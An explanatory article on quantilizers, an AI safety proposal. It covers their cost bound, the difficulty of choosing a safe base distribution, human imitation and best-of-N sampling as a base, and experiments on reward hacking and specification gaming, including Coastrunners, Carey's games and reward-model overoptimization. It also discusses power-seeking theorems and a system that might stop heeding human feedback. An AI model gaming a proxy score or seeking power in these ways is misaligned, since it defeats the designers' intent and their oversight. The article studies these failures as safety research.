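# The base-distribution problem for quantilizers and the use of human imitation to solve it

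## How a quantilizer works and what its safety guarantee assumes

A quantilizer is a proposed AI agent that picks an action at random from the best-scoring fraction of some distribution of ordinary actions, rather than always taking the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, introduced the idea in 2015, and her paper appeared at AAAI's 2016 workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*. A theorem guarantees that, on average, a quantilizer does at most a fixed multiple of the harm that would result from sampling the distribution of ordinary actions directly. Designers therefore need a distribution that does little harm, which is hard to write down by hand. One natural idea is to learn it from what people do, but then it matters whether the theorem still holds when the learned distribution is slightly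 wrong.

The design remains mostly on paper. The *Quantilization* page on LessWrong, the forum that carries much of the discussion, describes it as more a theoretical tool than something an engineer could build today.

### The trouble with the best-scoring action

MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, gives her example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market. The agent is scored only on the money it makes, so if the most profitable plan would also crash the market, it follows that plan.

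The *proxy utility* U(a) is the score that the designers wrote down, or trained into the system, for an action a. The *hidden cost* c(a) is the harm the action does that U leaves out. The real worth of the action is U(a) − c(a). Taylor assumes that c(a) is never negative, so the proxy can overrate an action but never underrate it.

Maximizing U can go badly even when nearly every available action is harmless, because a single bad plan is enough if it ranks highest, and a more thorough search is more likely to find it. This already happens on a small scale in ordinary machine learning. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners for points and circled in one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

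An older remedy is to *satisfice*, which means accepting any plan that clears some threshold. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) explains why this falls short. If a clever system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability, the first strategy it considers may be to make as many paperclips as physics allows, which easily clears the threshold. A plan to build a separate maximizer and hand the job over to it might also clear the threshold. The threshold determines which plans are acceptable, but not which of them the agent will choose. Taylor's design addresses this by specifying probabilities for the agent's choice.

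### The definition

A quantilizer needs three inputs: the proxy utility U, a *base distribution* γ that gives each action a probability, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. MIRI suggests a γ that weights each action by how likely a human is to perform it.

The agent ranks the actions by U, from best to worst. It then goes down the list, adding up the probabilities that γ gives to the actions, and stops when the total reaches q. It discards the actions below that point. If the last action would push the total past q, the agent keeps only enough of that action's probability to bring the total to exactly q. It then divides the remaining probabilities by q, so that they sum to 1, and draws one action at random from the resulting distribution.

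Suppose a trading agent has four plans, with invented figures for each. The right-hand columns give the probability that a quantilizer picks each plan at different values of q.

| Plan | U | γ (same as q = 1) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner a thinly traded stock | 10 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Exploit a rare price gap | 8 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Buy undervalued shares | 5 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
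| Buy an index fund | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected U | | 3.5 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 10 |

The first plan has a base probability of 0.04 and the second has 0.10, which together exceed q = 0.1. The agent therefore keeps only 0.06 of the second plan's probability. Dividing by 0.1 gives a 0.40 probability of choosing the first plan and a 0.60 probability of choosing the second.

At q = 1, the agent samples from γ and the ranking has no effect. If γ describes human behaviour, this is pure imitation. As q shrinks, the agent approaches a maximizer. In the table, it becomes one when q falls to 0.04, the probability that γ gives to the top plan. At every q, the agent can choose only actions to which γ gives nonzero probability.

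A quantilizer needs a rule for handling ties in the ranking, but the choice of rule is harmless. Carey, following Taylor, puts tied actions in an arbitrary order. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a closed-form definition that divides the leftover probability among the actions at the cutoff in proportion to γ.

An agent can approximate a quantilizer without listing every possible action. It can draw a large batch of samples from γ, sort them by U, and pick one at random from the top fraction q of the batch. The batch has to contain many more than 1/q samples for this to be accurate, so a very small q requires a very large batch.

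### The cost bound

Write Q for the quantilizer's distribution over actions. The proof takes two lines:

$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q} \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

The first line holds because an action above the cut gets exactly γ(a)/q, an action below it gets zero, and the action on the cut gets part of γ(a)/q. The second line follows from multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over actions. This step needs Taylor's assumption that c(a) is never negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. It therefore fails if actions can have hidden benefits as well as hidden costs.

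The proof doesn't use U, so the bound holds even if the ranking is foolish or an enemy chose it to put the worst actions first. It also holds if nobody knows which actions carry the hidden cost. All the protection comes from the cap on how far the agent can raise any action's probability above its level in γ.

The same cap limits how often a quantilizer builds a maximizer and hands the job over to it. MIRI's announcement notes that a quantilizer will avoid delegating if delegation is very unlikely under γ. By the first inequality, if people would delegate in this way once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so at most ten times in a million, even if it judges that delegating would score highest.

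Suppose γ gives probability one in a million to a catastrophic plan with a hidden cost of 1,000,000, and every other plan has zero cost. The expected cost of sampling from γ is 1, so the theorem limits a quantilizer's expected cost to 10 at q = 0.1 and to 100 at q = 0.01. If the catastrophic plan ranks first, the quantilizers reach these limits exactly. At q = 0.1, for example, the plan's probability rises to ten in a million. If the plan falls below the cut, their expected cost is zero. A maximizer that ranks the plan first always chooses it, at a cost of 1,000,000. A quantilizer with q at one in a million would do the same, and its bound would be uninformative because it would equal the highest possible cost, 1,000,000.

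These figures are averages. An unlucky draw from the quantilizer with q = 0.1 still causes the full loss of one million, and the theorem guarantees only that such draws are rare.

### Why quantilizing is the best use of the cap

Taylor proved that no other way of shifting probability towards high-scoring actions gives higher expected utility than quantilizing at the same level of protection. The proof is in "Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint", a post dated 28 September 2015 on LessWrong.

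The first part of the result is that a quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility U of any strategy whose *density ratio* to γ never exceeds 1/q. The density ratio is the probability the strategy gives an action divided by the probability γ gives it. Any other strategy S under this cap gives some high-ranking action less probability than the cap allows and puts the difference on lower-ranking actions. Moving that probability to the higher-ranking action, until it reaches its cap, never lowers the expected U. Repeating this step turns S into the quantilizer, so the expected U of S cannot have been higher than the quantilizer's.

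The reason to cap the density ratio, rather than some other measure of distance from γ, is that it determines how much S can increase the expected hidden cost in the worst case. Suppose the designers know only that γ's expected hidden cost is at most k, not which actions carry it. Let t be the largest density ratio that S reaches, on some action a*. In the worst case, a* carries all the hidden cost, with size k/γ(a*). The expected cost is then k under γ and t times k under S, whatever probabilities S gives the other actions. If S ever takes an action that has probability zero under γ, the worst case has no limit, because the bound on γ's expected cost doesn't restrict the cost of that action.

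Carey points out a problem with a common compromise, in which an agent picks the one action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and resemblance to the demonstrations. When actions form a continuum, such as a robot's joint angles, each individual action has probability zero under a smooth γ. An agent that deterministically picks one action therefore has an infinite density ratio there, however human-like the action looks. A quantilizer avoids this by randomizing, so the guarantee requires the random draw.

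Taylor and colleagues' optimality result is for the worst case: quantilizing is optimal when the unknown cost function is the least convenient one that still assigns little expected cost to the average action. Real hidden costs may be less adversarial, and designers who know roughly which actions are harmful can do better by excluding them outright. But Taylor gave a reason to take the worst case seriously in a second post, published in January 2016, on Goodhart's law (the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control).

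U can be treated as an estimate of an action's true worth, with an error that averages at most k under γ. A common action cannot have a large error, because that alone would push the average above k, but a rare action can. With k = 1, an action with probability one in a million could have an error of up to 1,000,000, the size of the catastrophe in the example above. A maximizer picks the action with the highest estimate, and even without an adversary, the highest estimates may well be the ones with the largest errors.

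### What the designers still have to supply

If γ's expected hidden cost is at most k, in the same units as U, then a quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected U minus k/q. Lowering q raises both expected U and k/q. For the trading agent with k = 0.2, pure imitation guarantees 3.3 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees 6.8. With k = 1, imitation guarantees 2.5, q = 0.5 guarantees 4.0, and q = 0.1 guarantees only −1.2. This worst case is possible. If all the hidden cost comes from cornering the stock, that plan has a hidden cost of 25, and a quantilizer that picks it 40% of the time has a true performance of −1.2. The right q therefore depends on k, which is a property of γ that the theorem does not provide.

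The bound also covers only a single draw. MIRI's announcement mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the first line of the proof suggests one way this can happen. An agent that quantilizes afresh at every step can raise the probability of each choice by a factor of 1/q, and these factors multiply across steps. With q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of three choices can become 1,000 times as likely as it was under γ. Treating a whole policy, meaning a rule for acting throughout the task, as one action and quantilizing once avoids this. Carey sets up multi-step tasks this way. This restores the factor of 1/q, but γ must then be a distribution over entire courses of behaviour, which is much more to specify.

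The theorem puts no limit on γ's own expected cost. If the catastrophic plan has probability one in a thousand under γ instead of one in a million, sampling from γ has an expected cost of 1,000 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may have an expected cost as high as 10,000, but the theorem still holds. Taylor and colleagues regard this as the main problem with quantilizers. They want a γ for which a random action from the top 1% will probably solve the task, while a random action from the whole of γ is still safe. These requirements are in tension. A γ that puts nearly all its probability on doing nothing is safe enough, but its top 1% may contain nothing useful. Widening γ until it includes real solutions may also let in the plans that the designers feared.

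## Why a safe distribution of normal actions is hard to specify

### Solutions must be far more common than disasters

Let s be the probability that a random action from γ solves the task. A quantilizer can raise the probability of any set of actions by a factor of at most 1/q, so it succeeds with probability at most s/q, even if the proxy utility ranks every solution above every failure. To succeed nearly always, it therefore needs a q of about s or less. At q = s, its hidden cost can be up to 1/s times that of γ.

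The same factor applies to disasters. Suppose an action sampled from γ has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and the catastrophic actions score well on the proxy.

| Chance that a random action solves the task (s) | Cost factor at q = s | Highest possible chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
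| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The second row matches Taylor and colleagues' standard, that a random action from the top 1% probably works. To keep the final risk below one in a million, designers would need a γ that goes wrong less than once in 100 million draws. Confirming that by trial, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 million draws without a catastrophe.

Making γ more cautious across the board doesn't reduce the final risk. Suppose the designers replace γ with a mixture that does nothing 99% of the time and samples from the old γ otherwise. Catastrophes and solutions both become 100 times rarer in a random draw, so q has to shrink by the same factor and the final risk is unchanged. The risk depends on the ratio of catastrophes to solutions. To improve that ratio, the designers must remove a larger share of catastrophes than of solutions, which takes at least partial knowledge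 of the hidden cost, and they lack this by assumption.

If high scores come only with high hidden costs, the proxy is at fault and no choice of q can fix it, since every small q selects actions with high hidden costs. Even when good actions with low hidden costs exist, a large q mixes them with mediocre ones, and a small q may exclude them in favor of higher-scoring actions with high hidden costs. For the trading agent from the previous section, quantilizing at q = 0.5 has a better guarantee than imitation only if γ's expected hidden cost is below 2.5. At q = 0.1, the limit is about 0.59. Quantilizing is worthwhile when γ contains actions that are fairly common and much better than average.

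A variant of the design uses a margin instead of a fraction, picking among all actions that score within, say, 10% of the best. This avoids mediocre actions but is more likely to select harmful ones. The trading agent's only remaining plan would be to corner the stock. A more promising fix is to change the task so that it has many safe solutions. Designers might ask for a single paperclip, give no credit for more, and leave suitable wire and tools within reach. If one safe plan exists, many small variations on it are probably safe too, but the designers still have to predict correctly that the plan is safe.

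### Uniform distributions

The simplest candidate for γ gives every available action the same probability. It needs no data and seems neutral, but the probabilities depend entirely on how the designers list the actions. Among the trading agent's four plans, cornering a thinly traded stock gets a probability of 25%. If the designers list that plan separately for each of 97 companies, the list has 100 entries and cornering gets a total of 97%, although the market is the same. Continuous choices have the same problem. For an order of between 1 and 1,000,000 shares, a uniform distribution over the number of shares puts 90% of the probability on orders above 100,000, while a uniform distribution over its logarithm puts about 17% there.

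Fine-grained lists also make solutions extremely rare. There are about 10^143 strings of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space. Even if a trillion trillion of them described workable plans, s would be about one in 10^119, so the cost bound would be useless.

A theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives another reason for doubt. It applies to quantilizers with a uniform base over a finite set of outcomes, where one group of outcomes contains n copies of a smaller group. Reassigning any utility function's values among the outcomes produces different versions of that function. At least n times as many of these versions make the quantilizer favour the larger group as make it favour the smaller one.

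The paper's main illustration is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three endings: a ghost kills the player, the player reaches a cherry, or the player reaches an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. At q = 1/3, the quantilizer picks the ending with the highest utility, so the player survives under four assignments and dies under two. At q = 2/3, it picks evenly between the top two endings, so the player always survives under two assignments and has an even chance of dying under the other four. Death is therefore never more likely than survival at q = 2/3.

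Survival is harmless in Pac-Man, but the same counting argument applies to an agent that can reach more outcomes by gathering resources or staying switched on. The proof relies on a symmetry in which swapping the utilities of two outcomes also swaps their probabilities, because a uniform quantilizer responds only to expected utilities. A γ that makes some outcomes unlikely whatever their utility breaks this symmetry, so the theorem doesn't extend to a base drawn from human behaviour. The theorem also holds only for most reassignments of a utility function, and the one that the designers write may be an exception. Still, a uniform γ does nothing to discourage power-seeking, which is one of the hidden costs that designers most want γ to make rare.

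### A setting where uniform choice works

Uniform choice does have a guarantee if many options are useful and few are deceptive. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that moves among N states and observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each. The observed reward may be wrong in at most m states. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

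Their agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state uniformly from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. The proof assumes that the agent can travel between any two states and can stay in any state. It also assumes that, for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. For example, at least half the states must have a true reward of at least 1/2.

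Under these assumptions at least (1 − δ)N states clear the threshold. In the worst case all m corrupt states are among them and have a true reward of zero. The agent's expected true reward per step is then at least δ(1 − m/((1 − δ)N)), which is highest at δ = 1 − √(m/N). This gives the bound

$$\text{average regret} \;\le\; 1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{m/N}\right)^2,$$

where regret is the shortfall in true reward compared with an agent that knows which states are corrupt. If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the average regret is at most about 0.06. If 1% are, it is at most 0.19. Agents that maximize observed reward can have a regret close to 1 under the same conditions, as can agents that maximize their best estimate of true reward.

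The assumptions provide what designers of γ struggle to find. With 0.1% of the states corrupt, at least 3% meet the threshold, so acceptable states outnumber corrupt ones by about thirty to one. The agent can lose at most 1 unit of reward per step and can always leave a state, so visiting every state once does no lasting harm. Exploring this way would be unsafe for an agent that could crash a market. Everitt and colleagues note that the assumption that an agent can remain in any state rarely holds outside toy problems.

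Their result also depends on sampling states rather than actions or policies. In one of their examples, a single action leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward just below 1, and every other action leads to a corrupt state that appears to be worth 1. With 100 actions, a random action reaches the corrupt state 99% of the time, while choosing uniformly between the two states reaches it half the time. Sampling among high-scoring policies can fail in the same way, because many of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state by different routes. Everitt and colleagues' general version therefore looks for policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states, and favours policies with larger sets. They offer it for theoretical purposes only, because it requires estimating the value of every policy.

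### Single steps or whole policies

For tasks that take multiple steps, the designers must also decide whether to quantilize each step or the whole policy. Quantilizing n steps separately can make a sequence of actions up to (1/q)^n times as likely as it is under the base distribution γ. Even with a mild setting of q = 0.5, this factor exceeds a million after 20 steps, so a sequence that γ produces once in a million attempts could become certain.

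The designers could compensate by having the agent optimize less at each step. To keep the overall factor at 100 over 100 steps, they would need a q of about 0.955 per step, so the agent could discard only the worst 4.5% of its options each time. The exponential factor also disappears if the harm from each step is independent of the other steps, but long plans usually do good or harm because their steps build on one another.

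Quantilizing whole policies avoids this growth, so the designers can use a much smaller q. If q is one in a million, the agent chooses from the top millionth of all the courses of behaviour that γ might produce. It can make a particular disaster certain only if γ had at least a one-in-a-million chance of causing it. This limit might well exclude the worst outcomes if γ describes careful people.

The obvious difficulty is the number of policies. With only 20 states and five actions in each, there are about 95 trillion ways to assign one action to every state. But the problem is easier in a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, if the hidden cost is a sum of unknown penalties, one for each action taken in each state. The worst case then depends on how many times more often the agent takes some action in some state than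 γ would, and the designers can cap that ratio at 1/q. An algorithm can find the best policy under the cap in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not qualitatively harder than ordinary maximization. The resulting policy needs no memory of earlier states, and if the agent discounts future rewards at a constant rate, it can follow the same rule at every step.

Penalizing single steps makes the calculation manageable, but it limits the kinds of harm the guarantee covers. Two purchases may be harmless on their own but dangerous together, and the penalty can capture this only if the state records the earlier purchase. The designers also still need a γ for the whole process.

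### Hidden benefits as well as hidden costs

In the *robust reward problem*, an action's hidden effect may be good or bad, whereas the cost bound assumes it is always harmful. The designers know only that the average hidden effect under γ is no worse than −k, and they want the best guarantee on the sum of the proxy utility and the hidden effect.

If hidden effects are never positive, quantilizing gives the best guarantee, although the best q may be 1. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good but never worse than −b, a quantilizer that discards any action entirely can guarantee no more than its expected proxy utility minus b. Maximizing guarantees more, because its proxy utility is higher and its worst hidden effect is still −b. Imitation may guarantee even more. For the trading agent with k = 1, maximizing guarantees 10 − b and imitation guarantees 2.5, so maximizing has the better guarantee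 only if b is below 7.5.

If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Suppose that buying an index fund has a hidden benefit of 36, buying undervalued shares has a hidden cost of 50, and no other action has hidden effects. γ picks the fund half the time and the shares 36% of the time, so the hidden effects average to zero under γ. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 never buys the fund and buys the shares 72% of the time, for an expected loss of 36. Multiplying both effects by 1,000 leaves the average under γ at zero but raises the quantilizer's expected loss to 36,000. The same construction works against any strategy that departs from γ, because any such strategy must make some actions more likely and others less likely.

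The assumption of pure harm looks hard to defend for an agent that acts freely in the world, because such an agent has large, long-lasting effects, both good and bad. The assumption is more plausible for a limited task in which the proxy and γ together reflect everything important and the agent doesn't make some large unrecognized benefit rarer. One reply is that operators who noticed a lost benefit could switch the agent off and correct the proxy. They couldn't do this for a benefit they had never known about, but that loss may be tolerable. This reply is reasonable for gradual losses in a supervised task, but it relies on the operators' vigilance instead of the theorem.

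### Weighting actions by their impact

One way to build γ without a model of people is to assign lower probabilities to actions with a greater impact on the world. Impact could be measured by *attainable utility preservation*, which penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Alex Turner, who developed it, agreed in a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP that it belongs to research on minimizing side effects.

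Such a γ would explicitly favor low-impact actions, but the number of actions at each level of impact would still matter. Suppose each high-impact action gets a thousandth of the probability of a low-impact one. If the list contains a million high-impact actions for every low-impact one, the high-impact actions together get 99.9% of the probability. The designers therefore still need a sensible way to list actions before weighting them.

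Impact is also an imperfect measure of harm. Taylor and colleagues discuss penalties based on how much the predicted state of the world differs from what would have happened if the system had done nothing. A system told to build a house with little impact might then keep the owner from moving in, because living there would affect the owner's career and the local economy. They expect the problem to be worse for large-scale goals such as curing cancer. A γ based on such a penalty would assign low probability to the cure as well as to disasters, and might not make the cure more likely relative to them.

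One proposal is to separate effects that follow causally from achieving the goal, such as the owner having a home, from other effects. This only partly helps, because the later collapse of a badly designed house also follows from the house being built, while spending money on materials is an acceptable effect that doesn't.

### Learning which distribution is safe

In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, proposes letting the system improve its own base distribution. The quantilizer selects from question-answering systems. People supply an initial distribution over these systems that they believe is safe, and a way to score the systems based on human feedback. The quantilizer uses both to produce a new distribution. The procedure then draws two systems from it, asks one for a scoring rule and the other for a safe distribution, and quantilizes again. A learned model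 approximates the result of each round to keep the computation manageable, and the process repeats until further rounds change nothing.

Human feedback can cover how a system reasons as well as what it answers. The system takes this feedback literally in the first round and may interpret it more intelligently in later rounds. Demski acknowledges the danger that a partly trained system may become confident that people are mistaken and stop listening to them.

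Repetition also weakens the safety guarantee. If each safe distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and q is 1%, each round carries a risk of up to one in 10,000, and a hundred rounds could bring the total to about 1%. The total could be higher because a bad scoring rule in one round can corrupt the distributions that later rounds propose. If each round instead carried half the risk of the previous one, the total would never exceed one in 5,000. Demski hopes that systems will get better at detecting catastrophe over the rounds, but has no argument that they will improve fast enough.

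Another objection is that few systems in the first round will fit the feedback closely enough to keep improving in the intended direction, so q has to be very small. Many others may have values that are just as coherent but wrong, and those systems would steer later rounds in the wrong direction. If their total probability under the initial distribution is greater than q, the bound on the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

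Sampling only small modifications of a system that already works well would make this easier, because catastrophes would then need to be rare only among systems near that one. The designers would have to define "near" carefully. A system might differ from a good one in a single answer, and that answer might recommend a scoring rule that later reverses the system's values. Demski concludes that quantilizers may be the wrong starting point for the project. The proposal also still needs an initial γ, and most of the general knowledge in its first round would come from a large collection of questions that people have answered.

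## Learning the base distribution from human behaviour

People leave extensive records of what they do, and very little of it is catastrophic. A model trained on those records could supply the γ that designers struggle to write down. It would give each action the probability that a person would take it, without anyone having to list the actions or say which are harmful. Under the cost bound, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then do at most ten times the expected harm of a person doing the same job.

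MIRI describes such an agent as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The proxy utility pushes it towards good results that a plain copy of a person would rarely reach, while γ keeps it to strategies that people might use. If the task is to cure cancer, the agent is unlikely to lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal disease, even if that plan scores highly on the proxy, because people almost never choose such plans.

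### From an objective to a prompt

Taylor, writing under a username as jessicata (2016), in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, worked out one way to train an agent of this kind. Taylor credits "Patrick" with the suggestion that an estimate of human behaviour could serve as the base. This is probably Patrick LaVictoire, a co-author of *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The agent chooses a distribution P over actions to maximize

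$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[U] - \lambda D_\alpha(P\,\|\,\hat\gamma), \qquad D_\alpha(P\,\|\,\hat\gamma) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}\left[\left(\frac{P(a)}{\hat\gamma(a)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right],$$

where γ̂ is the learned base distribution and λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from it. The number α controls how heavily the largest density ratios count. As α goes to infinity, the penalty becomes the logarithm of the single largest ratio, and the best P is a quantilizer. At α = 1 the penalty is the KL divergence, an average that tolerates a very large ratio on a few actions. An engineer can estimate the penalty from samples, provided that both P and γ̂ can report the probability of any given action.

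Taylor and colleagues also considered imitation as an objective in its own right. The system would aim to do what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think. This objective needs careful wording, because a system might operate on the human's brain to find out what that person would have done. In a simpler version, a system learns to answer questions as one person would, using a large collection of that person's answers. A second system could classify answers as real or imitated, and the first could be trained to produce imitations that the second classifies as real. But if the second system can judge only grammar and not content, the first will learn only to write grammatical answers.

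Large language models made the proposal much easier to picture. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) prompts a model trained on human text with a statement that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish a certain task and is about to describe how. The model's probability distribution over continuations is γ̂ for that task.

### Drawing samples and keeping the best

The agent then draws N continuations, scores each one with U, and acts on the highest-scoring one. This is *best-of-N sampling*, which engineers already use to improve language models' answers. If the training data included scores, the designers could skip the sampling and prompt the model for an action with a score in, say, the top 5% of those in the data.

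Best-of-N obeys the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive its exact distribution:

$$\pi_{N}(a) = \hat\gamma(a)\; p_{\le}(a)^{N-1} \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{p_{<}(a)}{p_{\le}(a)}\right]^{i-1}.$$

Here p_<(a) is the probability that a random draw scores worse than a, and p_≤(a) is the probability that it scores no better than a. The power of p_≤(a) is at most 1 and the sum is at most N, so no action becomes more than N times as likely as it is under γ̂. The same limit holds for any selection rule, because the agent can choose an action only if it appears among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most Nγ̂(a).

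A quantilizer always picks from the top fraction q of the base distribution, but best-of-N picks a lower-ranked action when none of its N samples fall in the top 1/N. When N is large and each action is rare, this happens about 37% of the time. For the trading agent with the four plans, best-of-10 corners the stock 34% of the time, exploits the price gap 44% of the time and buys undervalued shares 22% of the time. Its expected U is 8.0, compared with 8.8 for the quantilizer with q = 0.1.

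Picking at random from the best few samples in a larger batch comes closer to a true quantilizer, and the cap holds for any batch size. If the agent picks uniformly among the top k of N samples, each sample has at most a 1/k chance of being selected, so the cap is N/k. Choosing from the top 100 of 1,000 samples therefore gives a cap of 10, the same as q = 0.1.

Strong selection takes a lot of computing power because each further bit of selection doubles the number of samples needed. Keeping the best of 1,000 samples can make an action about 2^10 times as likely, which is 10 bits of selection. The average shift, measured by KL divergence, is a little smaller. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a formula that limits it to log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 8.5 bits at N = 1,000. Jermyn concludes that a developer would probably gain more ability by using the same computing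 power to train a larger model for longer.

Sessa and colleagues train a second model to imitate the output of best-of-N, so that it needs to generate only one sample per answer instead of N. They can then repeat the process on the new model. Applying best-of-N to the output of best-of-N is equivalent to applying best-of-N² to the original model, so three rounds at N = 10 amount to selecting the best of 1,000 samples. This reduces the compute needed for strong selection but gives no extra protection, because the cap on how much more likely an output can become than under the original model also rises to a factor of 1,000. The trained model also matches the intended distribution only approximately.

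The guarantee weakens much faster for agents that act over many turns. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one language model propose four or eight actions at every turn of a computer task and a more capable model choose among them. Accuracy rose by 5–10%. But choosing among eight actions can make an action up to eight times as likely, and these factors multiply across turns, so over 20 turns a particular sequence could become about 10^18 times as likely. The cost bound is then too loose to be useful, so the agent's safety depends on how well the more capable model chooses.

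### What selection does with a flawed score

Best-of-N also shows directly what happens when U is wrong. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. They used a separate *reward model*, a network trained to predict human ratings, to pick one answer, and checked whether that answer was correct.

| Test | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
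|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Larger batches contain more unusual answers, and the reward model is least reliable on those. Even with the cap, if one answer in 600 has a flaw that always earns the top score, best-of-512 picks a flawed answer 57% of the time.

Yu and colleagues reduced the damage by penalizing unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtracted the network's prediction error from the reward model's score. Accuracy at N = 512 rose to 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model and choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error gave 22.1%, so including the reward model's score lowered accuracy at that level of selection.

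*Soft best-of-N* makes higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports tests of this method on models that control robots from images and instructions. With 75 candidates, softer selection gave only a modest improvement, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error. Selection that is too soft discards the score's useful information as well as its errors.

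A larger N doesn't necessarily make results worse. Wahi points out that if every answer's score is too high by the same amount, the ranking is still correct and selection does no harm. Bhandari and colleagues found that their agents followed instructions better, tested more and spent less time repeating failed commands. The damage depends on whether the highest-scoring samples are also the ones with inaccurate scores. These experiments test only the selection step, because none of the base models imitates a particular trusted person.

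### Carey's experiments with demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizing on recorded human play in 2019. The experiments used three games, each with a proxy score that an optimizer could exploit.

| Game | Human demonstrations | Proxy score | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of reaching the finish |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
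| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

True performance meant finishing quickly in Mountain Car, and staying up and moving forward in Hopper. In Video Pinball, it was the game score minus a penalty for time spent between the bumpers. Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network on them to predict the player's action in each situation. This method filters the data before training, whereas best-of-N filters the trained model's output. Carey tested quantilizers with q between 0.01 and 0.5 and compared them to a network trained on all the demonstrations and to a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

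The quantilizers beat the proxy maximizer on true performance in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. These results are weaker than Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines.

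Video Pinball is the only one of the three in which the hidden effect is never positive, as the cost bound requires, so it should have been the best case. But lowering q there produced no clear rise even in the proxy score, so the networks were probably not reproducing the play that Carey had selected. Keeping 1% of 380 games leaves about four to learn from, compared with 38 in Hopper. Carey names two sources of error that the theorem leaves out. The agent has only samples from the human distribution, and the network only approximates the selected part of it. The results are mainly evidence that a quantilizer trained on demonstrations can avoid grossly exploiting a proxy, and they give little reason to expect it to outperform the demonstrators.

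### When the prediction is too good

A model that predicts a person accurately may leave a quantilizer with almost nothing to select from. Suppose it assigns a 99.9% probability to a trader buying an index fund. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then buys the fund at least 90% of the time, however badly the fund scores, because quantilizing can raise the combined probability of all other actions from 0.1% to at most 10%. A less accurate model spreads its probability more widely, but some of that spread comes from uncertainty about what the person would do, and there is no reason to expect an action to be safe if the person would never take it. The trader could deliberately act at random to add variety, but would first need to know which actions to include and how often to take each, which is the original problem of specifying γ.

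One reply is that people often pass over a plan because it didn't occur to them, not because they judged it bad. Designers could therefore have the model predict what the person would do from many slightly different starting states. The options might come in another order, the room might be a little colder, or the person might have just thought of a random word. Pooling the predictions gives a wider range of actions the person could easily have taken.

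Some of these changes would make decisions worse, such as altering the temperature when someone is deciding whether to wear a jacket. Designers would have to pick suitable variations for each kind of task, which still requires some manual specification, though much less than writing out γ in full.

### Tasks that the AI cannot do as a person would

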